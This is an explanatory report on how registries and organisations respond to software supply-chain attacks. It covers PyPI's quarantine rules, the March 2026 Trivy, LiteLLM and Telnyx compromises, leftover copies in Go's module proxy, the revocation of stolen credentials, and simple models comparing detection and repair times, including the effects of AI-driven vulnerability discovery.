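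By June 2026, after the attacks in March, PyPI had added a way for administrators to quarantine one release and leave the rest of the project available, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026). PyPI also stopped advertising a quarantined release as the latest version. Quarantining a single release disrupts users much less if the report is wrong. But if the project still accepts uploads, administrators must also lock out the hijacker, as they did with LiteLLM, or the hijacker can publish another version.

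### When reports trigger quarantine automatically

Fiedler next proposed letting PyPI quarantine a project without waiting for an administrator. The original proposal would have required reports from at least two observers, or from one observer and one ordinary user. The system would have counted only one ordinary user, no matter how many reported the project.

PyPI had an automatic system running by August 2025, and Fiedler lowered its threshold in January 2026. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Feb. 11, 2026* (2026) describe a new feature that lets a report from a single, highly trusted researcher trigger quarantine, to catch newly published malware sooner. In its account of the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, PyPI adds that reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight, and promises a fuller explanation. Fiedler's recent posts on PyPI's blog did not include one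 as of late November 2026. The current rule is therefore known only in outline. One sufficiently trusted report can be enough, at least for a new package, and the weight of other reports depends on who sent them.

Automatic quarantine became much more common after the change. As of the January account, the system had handled 52 packages. In February it quarantined 131 of 233 reported packages, or 56%, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for March 11, 2026* (2026). By May the share was 74%, or 173 of 233. The lower threshold probably explains much of the rise, although better scanning by the researchers could have contributed.

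In May, the delay also shifted from before quarantine to after it. The median time from report to quarantine was effectively zero, while full removal took a median of about 23 hours. Fiedler spent much of that month at conferences, and about 80 reports were still awaiting review at the end of it. The system had already blocked most of the packages in this backlog, so they no longer endangered new users.

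For a typical package, the remaining exposure came almost entirely before the first report. The median time from upload was about 1.2 hours to the first report and about 1.3 hours to the first protective action, so a faster administrator could hardly have reduced it. However, one package in ten remained available for more than about 66 hours. The 60 packages that the system did not quarantine still needed a person to act, and the median of zero does not show how long they waited.

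### Telnyx and the wait for a second report

The automatic system also handled the attack on Telnyx, a Python package for a communications service, in March 2026. Attackers had published malicious versions with a stolen token, as they had done with LiteLLM a few days before. PyPI gives the times for both:

| Stage | Telnyx, automatic quarantine | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 19 min |
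| First report to quarantine | 1 h 57 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Total exposure | 3 h 42 min | 2 h 32 min |

The automatic quarantine of Telnyx took 45 minutes longer after the first report than the quarantine of LiteLLM, where user reports had sped up the staff's review. An automatic system can hide a package instantly, but if it requires several reports, it must wait until enough of them arrive. If the first report comes at 10:00 and the deciding one at 11:57, the quarantine happens at 11:57. An administrator who reads the first report at 10:05 and finds it convincing can act almost two hours sooner. The automatic system would probably be faster if every administrator were asleep.

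PyPI had already introduced quarantine after a single trusted report when the Telnyx attack happened, which makes the delay harder to explain. The first report may have come from an ordinary user, whose report alone was not enough to trigger quarantine. The system may instead have required more evidence because Telnyx was an established project and the new feature was meant for newly published packages. PyPI's timeline does not list the later reports, so either explanation is possible.

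Two cases cannot establish which method is faster. The attacks happened at different times, and LiteLLM's popularity brought in many reports quickly. Nobody knows how long Telnyx would have stayed online without the automatic system. The May statistics are better evidence that automation saves time, since they cover 233 packages. But most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages with few users, so the statistics may not predict how the system will handle the next hijacking of a popular project.

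### False and malicious reports

If a registry acts on malware reports, a rival or a vandal could make a legitimate package unavailable for hours by falsely reporting it. PyPI shows its reporting button only to logged-in users, partly so that it can trace abuse. The proposed limit of one ordinary report per project would also have stopped a crowd of fake accounts from triggering a quarantine without an observer's support.

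Other safeguards depend on a reporter's record. Since March 2024, PyPI has kept malware reports after deleting the projects they concern, and in January 2026 Fiedler added a tool for comparing reporters' accuracy. In May, all 209 reports from trusted observers proved correct, as did every report confirmed by two or more independent observers. Reports from a single observer were correct about 93% of the time. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, 93% accuracy would justify quarantine but not deletion.

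A month with 209 correct reports and no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level, if the reports were independent. At May's volume, that could mean two or three wrongful quarantines a month. A mistake about an obscure package could also go uncounted if its owner never complained, because PyPI's own administrators judge whether reports were correct.

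Reporters may not be independent of one another. By August 2024, PyPI had received reports from 76 people or organisations, but three of them had each sent more than 200. If two companies use similar scanners, or one copies the other's public warning, their agreement adds little evidence. An attacker who stole a trusted reporter's credentials could do more damage than one with a thousand fake accounts. An administrator can limit that damage by reversing the quarantine if somebody notices the mistake promptly.

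Even accurate reports can waste time. The foundation's board noted in March 2026 that it should tell researchers and teachers not to upload malware to PyPI as an exercise. It also wanted partners to help improve the scans behind the reports.

### Closing old releases to new files

PyPI has also made one kind of takedown less likely to be necessary by no longer letting maintainers add files to a release years after it first appeared. A release can contain several files, often one for each type of computer or version of Python. Before the change, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a poisoned file to an old, trusted release. Pinning the version would not always have protected users, because an installer might have chosen the new file as the best match for their computer. A lock file that recorded the exact contents of the approved files would have blocked the poisoned file.

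PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced that PyPI had stopped accepting new files for old releases. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, but the LiteLLM and Telnyx incidents had revived a discussion that began in 2024. Developers merged the change on 8 July 2026.

The main objection to the rule was that some projects add files to an old release to support a new version of Python. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A broader count in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects that had added files of any kind that late to releases made since the start of 2025. Their maintainers now have to publish a new version instead. Developers in the thread also complained that the rule broke automated tests that repeatedly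 upload to one old release on PyPI's practice site.

The rule makes the remaining takedowns simpler because an attacker with a stolen token can now add files only to releases from the past 14 days, or publish a new release. Before the rule, administrators who discovered a stolen token had to consider whether the attacker had added a file to any release in the project's history. A release could also be partly clean and partly malicious, and *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* notes that maintainers could not yank just one file from it. The rule does not prevent attacks like those on LiteLLM and Telnyx, which used new releases.

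## What still needs repair after a takedown

When a registry removes a malicious package, new downloads from that registry stop. But other servers may still offer copies, infected machines stay infected, and the attacker keeps every password and token the malware has already sent out. The registry can do little about most of this, because other people control the servers, machines and accounts that need repair.

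| What remains | Who can repair it | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cached and mirrored copies | Whoever runs each cache or mirror | Delete the copy |
| Lock files and built images | Each development team | Find and replace affected builds |
| Infected machines | Each machine's owner | Disconnect and rebuild |
| Stolen credentials | Each credential's owner, or the service that issued it | Revoke and replace |
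| Packages published with stolen credentials | Registries and maintainers | A new takedown for each |

### Copies on other servers

The best measurements of leftover copies come from the programming language Go. Authors usually publish Go packages, called modules, as repositories on GitHub. Developers' tools normally download them through a proxy run by Google, which keeps a copy of each version it has fetched. These copies make builds reproducible and protect against accidents like left-pad, because a program can still be built from the same files after an author deletes a repository. But the proxy preserves malicious modules in the same way.

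*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) examines a campaign that exploited this system in 2025. The attackers copied legitimate modules, republished them under new account names and added hidden code that downloaded and ran malware. The hidden code ran automatically in any program that imported the module. Fake accounts gave some of the repositories stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, to make them look trustworthy.

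For the first of their two datasets, the researchers searched GitHub between March and June 2025 for suspicious code, then checked which other repositories the fake accounts had starred. They found 2,113 malicious repositories, excluding 11 in which the attackers had inserted the code incorrectly.

The second dataset came from the proxy's public index, which lists module versions in the order they appeared. Bae and Yagemann collected 12.3 million entries and narrowed them to 60,232 modules that shared a name with another owner's module and had first appeared since March 2025. A scanner then reconstructed the hidden commands and flagged 2,297 module versions that downloaded and ran a file. Eight of these were legitimate installers, leaving 2,289 malicious module versions.

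Only 390 items were in both datasets. Many of the GitHub repositories had never entered the proxy's index, while the GitHub search had missed 83% of the malicious versions in the proxy. A response team working only from GitHub would have missed most of the malicious versions developers could still download.

Bae and Yagemann then ran two tests of whether modules outlast their repositories:

| Test | Gone from GitHub | Fetched from the proxy in July |
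|---|---|---|
| The 390 overlapping items, checked on GitHub in June | 74 | 74 (100%) |
| All 2,289 versions, checked on GitHub in August | 1,586 | 1,577 (99.4%) |

The first test is smaller, but it checked the proxy after the repositories had disappeared. All 74 were gone by June, and the proxy still supplied every one of the modules in July. If those 74 were representative, the true share still available would be at least 96%, with 95% confidence.

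The study's main result, that at least 99.4% of the versions gone from GitHub remained available through the proxy, comes from the larger test. This figure is weaker than it sounds because the researchers downloaded the modules in July and checked GitHub in August, so some repositories may still have been online when the modules were downloaded. Nine certainly were, since the researchers' tool got those modules from GitHub after failing to get them from the proxy. The larger test shows that the proxy had stored nearly all the modules, but the evidence that such copies survive the loss of the repository comes from the smaller test.

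After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. Those versions equal about 60% of the 2,289 in the proxy dataset, and the study doesn't account for the rest. Both organisations had to act because removing a repository from GitHub did not remove the proxy's copy.

The study covers one campaign, and its scanner recognises only that campaign's technique. The study also didn't count victims, so some of the available modules may never have infected anyone. The percentages should not be applied to npm or PyPI, which host packages themselves and can delete the original directly.

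Private copies of a malicious package can remain after any registry removes it. Many companies cache packages to speed up builds and protect against outages. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) advises users to search these caches for malicious copies of Trivy, a security scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026. Copies can also spread to another programming language's registry. In November 2025, an automated service copied a poisoned npm package into Java's Maven Central, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025).

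### Lock files and built images

A project's lock file, its record of exact package versions, may list the poisoned version if developers updated the file during the attack. Once the registry has deleted that version, a fresh installation should fail, which at least alerts the developers. But if the company's own cache still has a copy, the installation can succeed and infect another machine.

Compromised container images are harder to notice. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so a team can start it on many servers. An image built during an attack contains the malicious code itself, and a team can start it months later without downloading anything from the registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns people who built images with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM during the March attack, as well as people whose other packages installed LiteLLM automatically,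 who may not know they use it. LiteLLM's official image used pinned versions and was clean.

To find affected builds, a team has to search its records for the hours when the malicious version was available, but those hours can be uncertain. LiteLLM says the packages were uploaded at 10:39 UTC and were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11. Volunteers' scripts for finding affected builds search from 08:00 to 12:44 by default, so if PyPI is right, they miss the last 27 minutes. LiteLLM's written advice covers installations until 16:00, which is safer and takes little extra work to search.

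Searching by version name can also fail, because anyone with publishing rights can move a name such as "latest" to different contents. According to Docker, the Trivy attackers pointed "latest" at malicious contents again on 20 March, after the first cleanup. A team that deleted the bad image on the 19th could have downloaded malware again the next morning under the same name. Docker therefore recommends searching for the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents.

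### Infected machines

Uninstalling a malicious package may leave other malware behind. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the poisoned Trivy program installed a background service on developers' computers that regularly checked an address for more malware to run. One of the two poisoned LiteLLM versions added a file that Python reads every time it starts. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) recommends disconnecting affected machines and rebuilding them from a clean image, which avoids having to find every change the malware made.

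Many infected machines are build servers. In the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack of November 2025, malware stole credentials through npm packages and used them to infect more packages. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) classifies 59% of 6,943 machines in that attack as build servers. Wiz's estimate is higher, with only 23% of infections on developers' machines. Hosted build servers often exist for a single job and then disappear, so they may need no cleaning, but the credentials they held still work.

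The order of repairs can matter too. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a trap in a related attack on 11 May 2026. The malware installed a service that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the service deleted the user's home directory. The service stopped running after 24 hours.

A victim who revoked the token first could have lost those files within a minute. Disconnecting the machine first should prevent this, because the service would then receive no rejection from GitHub. However, the attacker could use the token for slightly longer.

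### Stolen credentials

Malware can copy a credential in seconds without disturbing the original, so the owner may not notice. The malicious code in Trivy's add-on for automated builds ran before the real security scan, which then finished normally. No registry can retrieve what such code has sent to an attacker. The owners can only make the stolen copies useless. They must work out which credentials the malware could read, revoke each one, issue a replacement and install it wherever the old one was used.

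Replacing stolen secrets (passwords, tokens and keys) can be a lot of work. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on the machines from the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack, and at least 3,760 still worked when the company tested them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and a program may fail after a replacement if the copy it reads isn't updated. The malware also uploaded some victims' data to other victims' GitHub accounts, so a company that searches only its own accounts could miss its leaked data.

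GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing secrets, also has the most recent long-term data on how long leaked credentials remain valid. It scans public code on GitHub and later retests the secrets it has confirmed as working. Of those from 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian also gives figures for later years:

| Year of the leak | Share still valid |
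|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners seem to either revoke a leaked secret fairly soon or leave it for years. About 23% of the secrets from 2025 had already stopped working, compared with only about 36% of those from 2022. Among the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2025, owners disabled at most about 9% over the following year. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

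These secrets leaked through public code, and their owners may respond differently if they know a secret was stolen. Owners' ignorance probably doesn't fully explain the delay in replacing them, because GitGuardian automatically emails people whose public code contains a secret, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. The company thinks many teams do nothing because replacing a credential could break the systems that use it. Some of the delay may be harmless, since GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets give access to little of value.

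About a week after the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack began, Wiz found that over 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked, even though the attack had been widely publicised and anyone could download much of the stolen data from GitHub.

Credentials that expire automatically needed much less repair, because almost all of them stopped working without any action by their owners. The stolen data included up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets, of which Wiz could verify about 2.5%, or at most 10,000. More than half of the verified secrets were short-lived tokens, and only 25 of these tokens still worked on 1 December.

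Hiding a leaked credential does not disable it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that working credentials exposed on websites stayed publicly visible for an average of 12 months, and only 10% disappeared in the first month. The study did not measure how long the credentials kept working. GitGuardian searched Docker image registries that companies had accidentally left open to the public. About 18% of the registries closed within weeks, but some credentials from the closed registries still worked.

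The issuer of a leaked credential can sometimes revoke it when the owner does not act. GitGuardian and Google identified leaked private keys for website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities, which revoked all the certificates. Revoking a credential without the owner's cooperation may take a working service offline, so the issuer needs good evidence of the leak.

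Shutting an agent down does not cancel stolen copies of its tokens, and agents increase the number of credentials that can leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company detected them.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

The attacks of March 2026 show how attackers can use credentials from one compromise to carry out the next. They began with Trivy, which many companies run in their automated builds.

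| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker steals a powerful token from Trivy's build system |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and starts replacing credentials |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attacker begins publishing malicious versions of Trivy and its add-ons |
| 20 March, 05:40 | Exposure to the last of the poisoned add-ons ends |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | The attacker publishes more malicious Trivy images |
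| 24 March, 10:39 | Malicious LiteLLM appears on PyPI |
| 27 March, 03:51 | Malicious Telnyx appears on PyPI |

According to the security company Snyk, the stolen token belonged to an automated account and was used in at least 33 of Aqua Security's build workflows. The Trivy team replaced its credentials after the theft, but not all at once. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) notes that an attacker with a still-valid token could have stolen the replacements.

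Suppose a build system has two keys, A and B, and an attacker has copied both. Staff replace A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If B lets its holder read the system's stored secrets, the attacker can use it on Monday night to copy the new A. The attacker then still has a working key after staff replace B on Tuesday. Docker advises revoking all the old credentials at once before issuing any new ones. This is safer, but it stops every process that depends on them until staff install the replacements.

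The attacker still had access on 19 March. Aqua Security says its team identified and contained that day's attack at about 20:38, just under three hours after it began. Parts of it lasted longer, exposing users of one add-on for about 12 hours. The attacker returned on 22 March, so the second round of credential replacement had also failed to remove all of the attacker's access.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of their builds. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how the theft probably happened. The build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version and ran it in an environment that also contained long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. The malicious Trivy could read those credentials, and the attacker then used them to publish the poisoned LiteLLM packages directly.

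Taking down Trivy's malicious versions could not protect LiteLLM once its credentials had been copied. Dholakia and Jaff don't say when the credentials were stolen. If they were stolen during the first Trivy attack, they remained usable for more than four days after the poisoned add-ons were gone. If they were stolen during the second, LiteLLM had less than two days to replace them.

The origin of the Telnyx attack is less certain. PyPI traces it to the Trivy compromise, but BeyondMachines' *TeamPCP Compromises Telnyx Python SDK on PyPI Using WAV Steganography, Steals Credentials* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Endor Labs think the publishing token most likely came from a machine infected through LiteLLM. Telnyx (2026) was still investigating when it published its notice.

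*TeamPCP Strikes Again* (Raj and Misal, Endor Labs, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM and Telnyx malware contained the same encryption key. The match is good evidence that one group carried out both attacks, but it does not show where the group got the token it used. The token appears to have come from an earlier compromise whose malicious packages had already been taken down.

LiteLLM and Telnyx have since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives an approved build system a short-lived token for each release. A short-lived token stolen on 19 March would have expired by the 24th. Trusted Publishing offers less protection against an attacker who is already inside the release process. In the attack of 11 May, malicious code took a short-lived token from a build server's memory and used it immediately. Unit 42 counted 84 malicious package files published within six minutes.

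### When a self-spreading package outruns revocation

The attackers in March chose their next targets, but some malware automates the whole chain. It steals a developer's publishing token, adds itself to that developer's packages and waits for other developers to install them. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many other publishers each infected publisher infects before its tokens are cancelled. Call this number *R*:

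*R* = new publishers infected per hour × average hours until revocation

If *R* is above one, each round of infections is larger than the last. If it is below one, the outbreak shrinks and eventually ends. Suppose that every infected publisher infects one other every six hours, and that the outbreak starts with ten publishers:

| Average time to revocation | *R* | Infected publishers in each round |
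|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, ... (about 20 in total) |
| 6 hours | 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, ... |
| 12 hours | 2 | 10, 20, 40, 80, ... |

In this example, publishers must revoke their tokens within six hours on average to stop the growth. The mean is the right average here because a token that works for longer can be used to infect more people. If nine out of ten publishers revoke their tokens in one hour and the tenth takes 100 hours, the mean is 10.9 hours and *R* is about 1.8, so the outbreak still grows.

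The formula assumes a steady rate of infection, but a real outbreak slows as it runs out of vulnerable publishers. A takedown also reduces the rate by removing packages that would have infected others. If takedowns halved the rate to one new publisher every 12 hours, owners would have an average of 12 hours instead of six to revoke their tokens.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 suggests that takedowns can have a large effect. The malware published stolen data in new GitHub repositories, so the number of new repositories is a rough measure of its spread. That number fell sharply on 24 November 2025, when npm and several affected projects removed malicious packages. Removing two of the packages made a big difference because they had caused over 60% of the infections. Some projects also revoked their tokens that day, but most of the stolen npm tokens still worked a week later, so revocation is unlikely to explain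 most of the fall.

The outbreak continued, with new repositories appearing at a rate of tens a day. On 1 December, more than 200 appeared in just over 12 hours. The tokens that still worked may have contributed to this increase, although Wiz does not identify its cause.

The number of infected packages is a poor guide to *R*, because one publisher can own hundreds. On 19 May 2026, an attacker used a single npm account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. The attack of 11 May is clearer evidence of spread between publishers. It began with 42 packages from one project and had reached 169 npm packages by the end of the day, including some from unrelated companies.

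Revoking every token stolen in one outbreak does not prevent the next. On 12 May, the group behind that month's attacks released the malware's source code, so other attackers can start a new outbreak with a newly stolen account. On 1 June, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and malware derived from that code to compromise at least 32 packages.

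## Why detection and repair take different amounts of time

In most of the package attacks described so far, somebody recognised the malware within hours, while repairs such as replacing stolen credentials took weeks. Much of this difference arises because detection needs only one observer, whereas repair continues until every affected party has finished. With many observers and many affected parties, detection would usually be faster even if each person worked at the same speed.

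### The first watcher and the last party

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that 20 people or scanners watch a system, and that each would take two hours on average to notice a problem alone. Their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so a watcher that has not yet noticed the problem has the same chance of noticing it in the next minute, however long it has been watching.

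If one watcher needs an average time *m*, the chance that they have still not noticed after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*). The problem stays undetected only if all *w* watchers miss it:

P(nobody has noticed by time *t*) = (e^(−*t*/*m*))^*w* = e^(−*wt*/*m*)

This is another exponential distribution, with an average of *m*/*w*, so the first of the 20 watchers notices after 120 ÷ 20 = 6 minutes on average.

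Now suppose that 100 parties must each repair something, and that each needs a day on average, with the same kind of distribution. By the same reasoning, the first of the 100 finishes after 1/100 of a day. The other 99 are no closer to finishing than when they started, so the next one finishes 1/99 of a day later. This continues until one party is left, which needs a full day more. The total is:

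1/100 + 1/99 + ... + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 5.2 days

For *n* parties, the sum is roughly ln *n* + 0.58, or about 9.8 days for 10,000 parties. In both cases, half of the parties finish within about 17 hours, so early progress is a poor guide to when the work will end.

With 100 parties, repair takes more than 1,200 times as long as detection, although a single repair takes only 12 times as long as a single watcher's search. The remaining factor of about 100 arises because detection is complete when the first of 20 watchers finds the harm, while repair is complete only when all 100 parties have finished.

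### Where independence fails

Twenty scanners that use the same rules behave like one scanner. Suppose one attack in ten gets past all of them and goes unnoticed for 30 days. The average detection time then rises from six minutes to about three days, although the median is still about five minutes.

Repairs can also depend on one another, which may lengthen or shorten the total time. If one team repairs all 100 systems in turn, at a day each, the work takes 100 days, while an automatic update that repairs them all together takes one day.

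Some owners cannot start repairs until others have finished theirs. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) tracked vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, through chains of Java packages that depend on one another. The mean time to a fix was 215 days at the start of the chain and 2,075 days ten levels later. The delay grew roughly evenly, by an average of 186 days per level.

### Causes outside the model

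The model assumes, without explanation, that a single repair takes longer than a single watcher's search. One reason is that a repair changes a working system, so staff may have to test it first, wait for an agreed time and prepare to undo it. A search can avoid these steps because a scanner can inspect a copy of a package without affecting anyone who uses it.

Skipping these steps can cause new damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that experts blame rushed patches (updates that fix flaws) because they change core systems. But in Gioino's *The whole internet screams at once* (2026), the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, sees "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling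 trend in outages.

Repair also needs authority. In the axios attack, a collaborator recognised the problem but lacked the permissions to lock out the hijacker. Similarly, companies may be able to see weaknesses in their suppliers' systems but can't fix them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined suppliers' cloud accounts that lacked a properly secured second login step. The suppliers fixed half of these faults within a month, but only 23% of suppliers fixed all of theirs. Fixing half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

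Acting on a suspicion usually takes more evidence than raising it. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report from an AI tool takes hours to days to assess, but the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

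Responders must also find everything that needs repair, whereas a watcher can detect the problem from a single example. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.08 million npm packages and all their dependencies. They found known vulnerabilities in 1,083 packages, but more than 200 times as many of the examined packages (232,836) relied on a vulnerable one, directly or through other packages.

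Finally, damage can spread until someone detects it, so late detection leaves more to repair. Suppose a problem reaches ten new machines an hour and detection stops the spread. The table compares repair by separate owners, who each need a day on average, with repair by a single team that fixes two machines an hour.

| Detection after | Machines affected | Separate owners, last one finishes | Single team finishes |
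|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 2.9 days | 5 hours |
| 10 hours | 100 | 5.2 days | 50 hours |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 7.5 days | 500 hours |

If detection takes ten times as long, repair also takes ten times as long with a single team, but only about 2.3 days longer with separate owners.

### When detection takes longer

With little or no monitoring, the model's order reverses, and detection takes longer than repair. If a clerk checks a set of records every 90 days, an error remains for an average of 45 days before the clerk can find it, even if correcting it takes only an hour. Some damage by AI agents has similarly gone unnoticed for months.

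Accidental flaws in software can take years to find. Robinson and colleagues studied about 1,500 vulnerabilities on npm. The median time from the release of the first vulnerable version was about 71 months to publication of the vulnerability and about 59 months to an available fix.

Developers often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, so publication often comes later than detection. About 83% of the vulnerabilities had a fix before publication, and the median fix came 19 days before it. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of about a year between discovery and publication. Most of the 71 months therefore probably passed before anyone discovered the flaw. The true delay is probably longer, because the data here also leave out flaws that nobody has discovered.

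The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study, by contrast, stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Malware has to do something for its author, such as read passwords or contact a server, and these actions leave traces that have no innocent explanation. A program with an accidental flaw works normally until someone exploits the flaw, so millions of people can use it without having any chance to notice. Having many users therefore helps far less in detecting flaws than in detecting malware.

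The 71 months also start at the release of the flaw, when it may not yet have harmed anyone. Starting from the first known attack gives a different picture. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) includes 52 exploited flaws for which the security company had complete timelines. Attackers exploited half of them before their public disclosure. Three examples show how the delay was divided:

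| Flaw | First attack to disclosure | Disclosure to average repair |
|---|---|---|
| WinRAR, a file-compression program | 110 days | 137 days |
| Follina, in a Windows support tool | 30 days | 55 days |
| Cisco IOS XE, software for network equipment | 30 days | 263 days |

Repair took longer than detection in these cases, though only slightly for WinRAR. Detection probably took longer than repair for a Windows flaw that attackers exploited 182 days before disclosure, since organisations usually patch office computers within weeks. Qualys warns that well-documented flaws may not be typical.

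Two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, show that seeing a problem is different from detecting it. The flaws were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because the researchers could not exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to develop working attacks, and PHP released fixes on 21 October.

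Repair may never be complete in this case either, because PHP 8.1 and older versions will receive no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Cran (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* that about three quarters of the PHP services that reveal their version run one of these older versions.

### How long organisations take to patch

Patching is a good test of the repair half of the model because many separate owners have to fix the same known flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Qualys tracked about 527 million cases of listed flaws on individual machines in the year to October 2025. Its survival curve shows the share of cases still unpatched at each age, including those nobody ever fixed.

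The right-hand column below continues the average pace of the first four weeks at a constant rate, as the model's exponential distribution would.

| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Still unpatched | Prediction at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| 364 | 9.0% | Less than 0.001% |

The model fits the first month very well, but after a year it predicts about 4,000 unpatched cases when the count was about 47 million. Even that count may be too low, because Qualys could not observe flaws listed late in the period for a full year.

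The model's main error is probably the assumption that all owners make repairs at the same speed. Qualys found median repair times below 14 days for laptops and similar devices, where automatic patching is common. For some network equipment and business servers, the medians ranged from 116 to 232 days. As the fast owners finish, slow owners make up a larger share of those left. Some may have stopped trying, since the unpatched share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between days 280 and 364. The model therefore understates how long the last repairs take.

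A median based only on finished repairs hides this problem because open cases don't count towards it until they are closed. The median was nine days from detection in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of cases still open 28 days after listing rose from 27% to 35%.

Verizon gives a much longer median of 43 days for full resolution, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Qualys's median of nine days is probably shorter because it counts each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as resolved only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. The model can reconcile the two figures, since a median repair time of nine days per machine implies a median of roughly 43 days for the last of about 20 machines to be repaired.

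There is disagreement about why patching became slower. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a maximum speed, or "speed of light", for repairs that need human approval. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated repair tools. Qualys's data give some reason to doubt such a limit, since the share of cases still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27% between 2022 and 2024 before rising again. A heavier workload is a simpler explanation for that rise. The number of cases grew by 78% in 2025, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11.

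### Whether AI narrows the difference

In 2026 AI seems to have sped up the discovery of software flaws more than their repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that used the Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

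Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the small number of patches suspicious and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The company attributes the small number partly to overloaded maintainers, but also to patches it had failed to count and to how early it took the count. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so the 14% patched by then is weak evidence of how many they would eventually fix.

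Repair was faster where organisations controlled the code. Companies used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the companies found, so the share they fixed is unknown.

Software suppliers have also started to release fixes more often. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). But the workload has grown too. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch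 flaws that Mythos had found. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the flood of patches had peaked, which could allow repairs to catch up with detection.

The Qualys curve ends in October 2025, before most of these changes, so it can't show whether organisations now patch faster. In the model, if automation let 9,900 of 10,000 parties finish in an hour on average while the other 100 still needed a day, the last party would finish after about 5.2 days instead of 9.8. Automating 99% of the repairs would therefore only roughly halve the time to completion.

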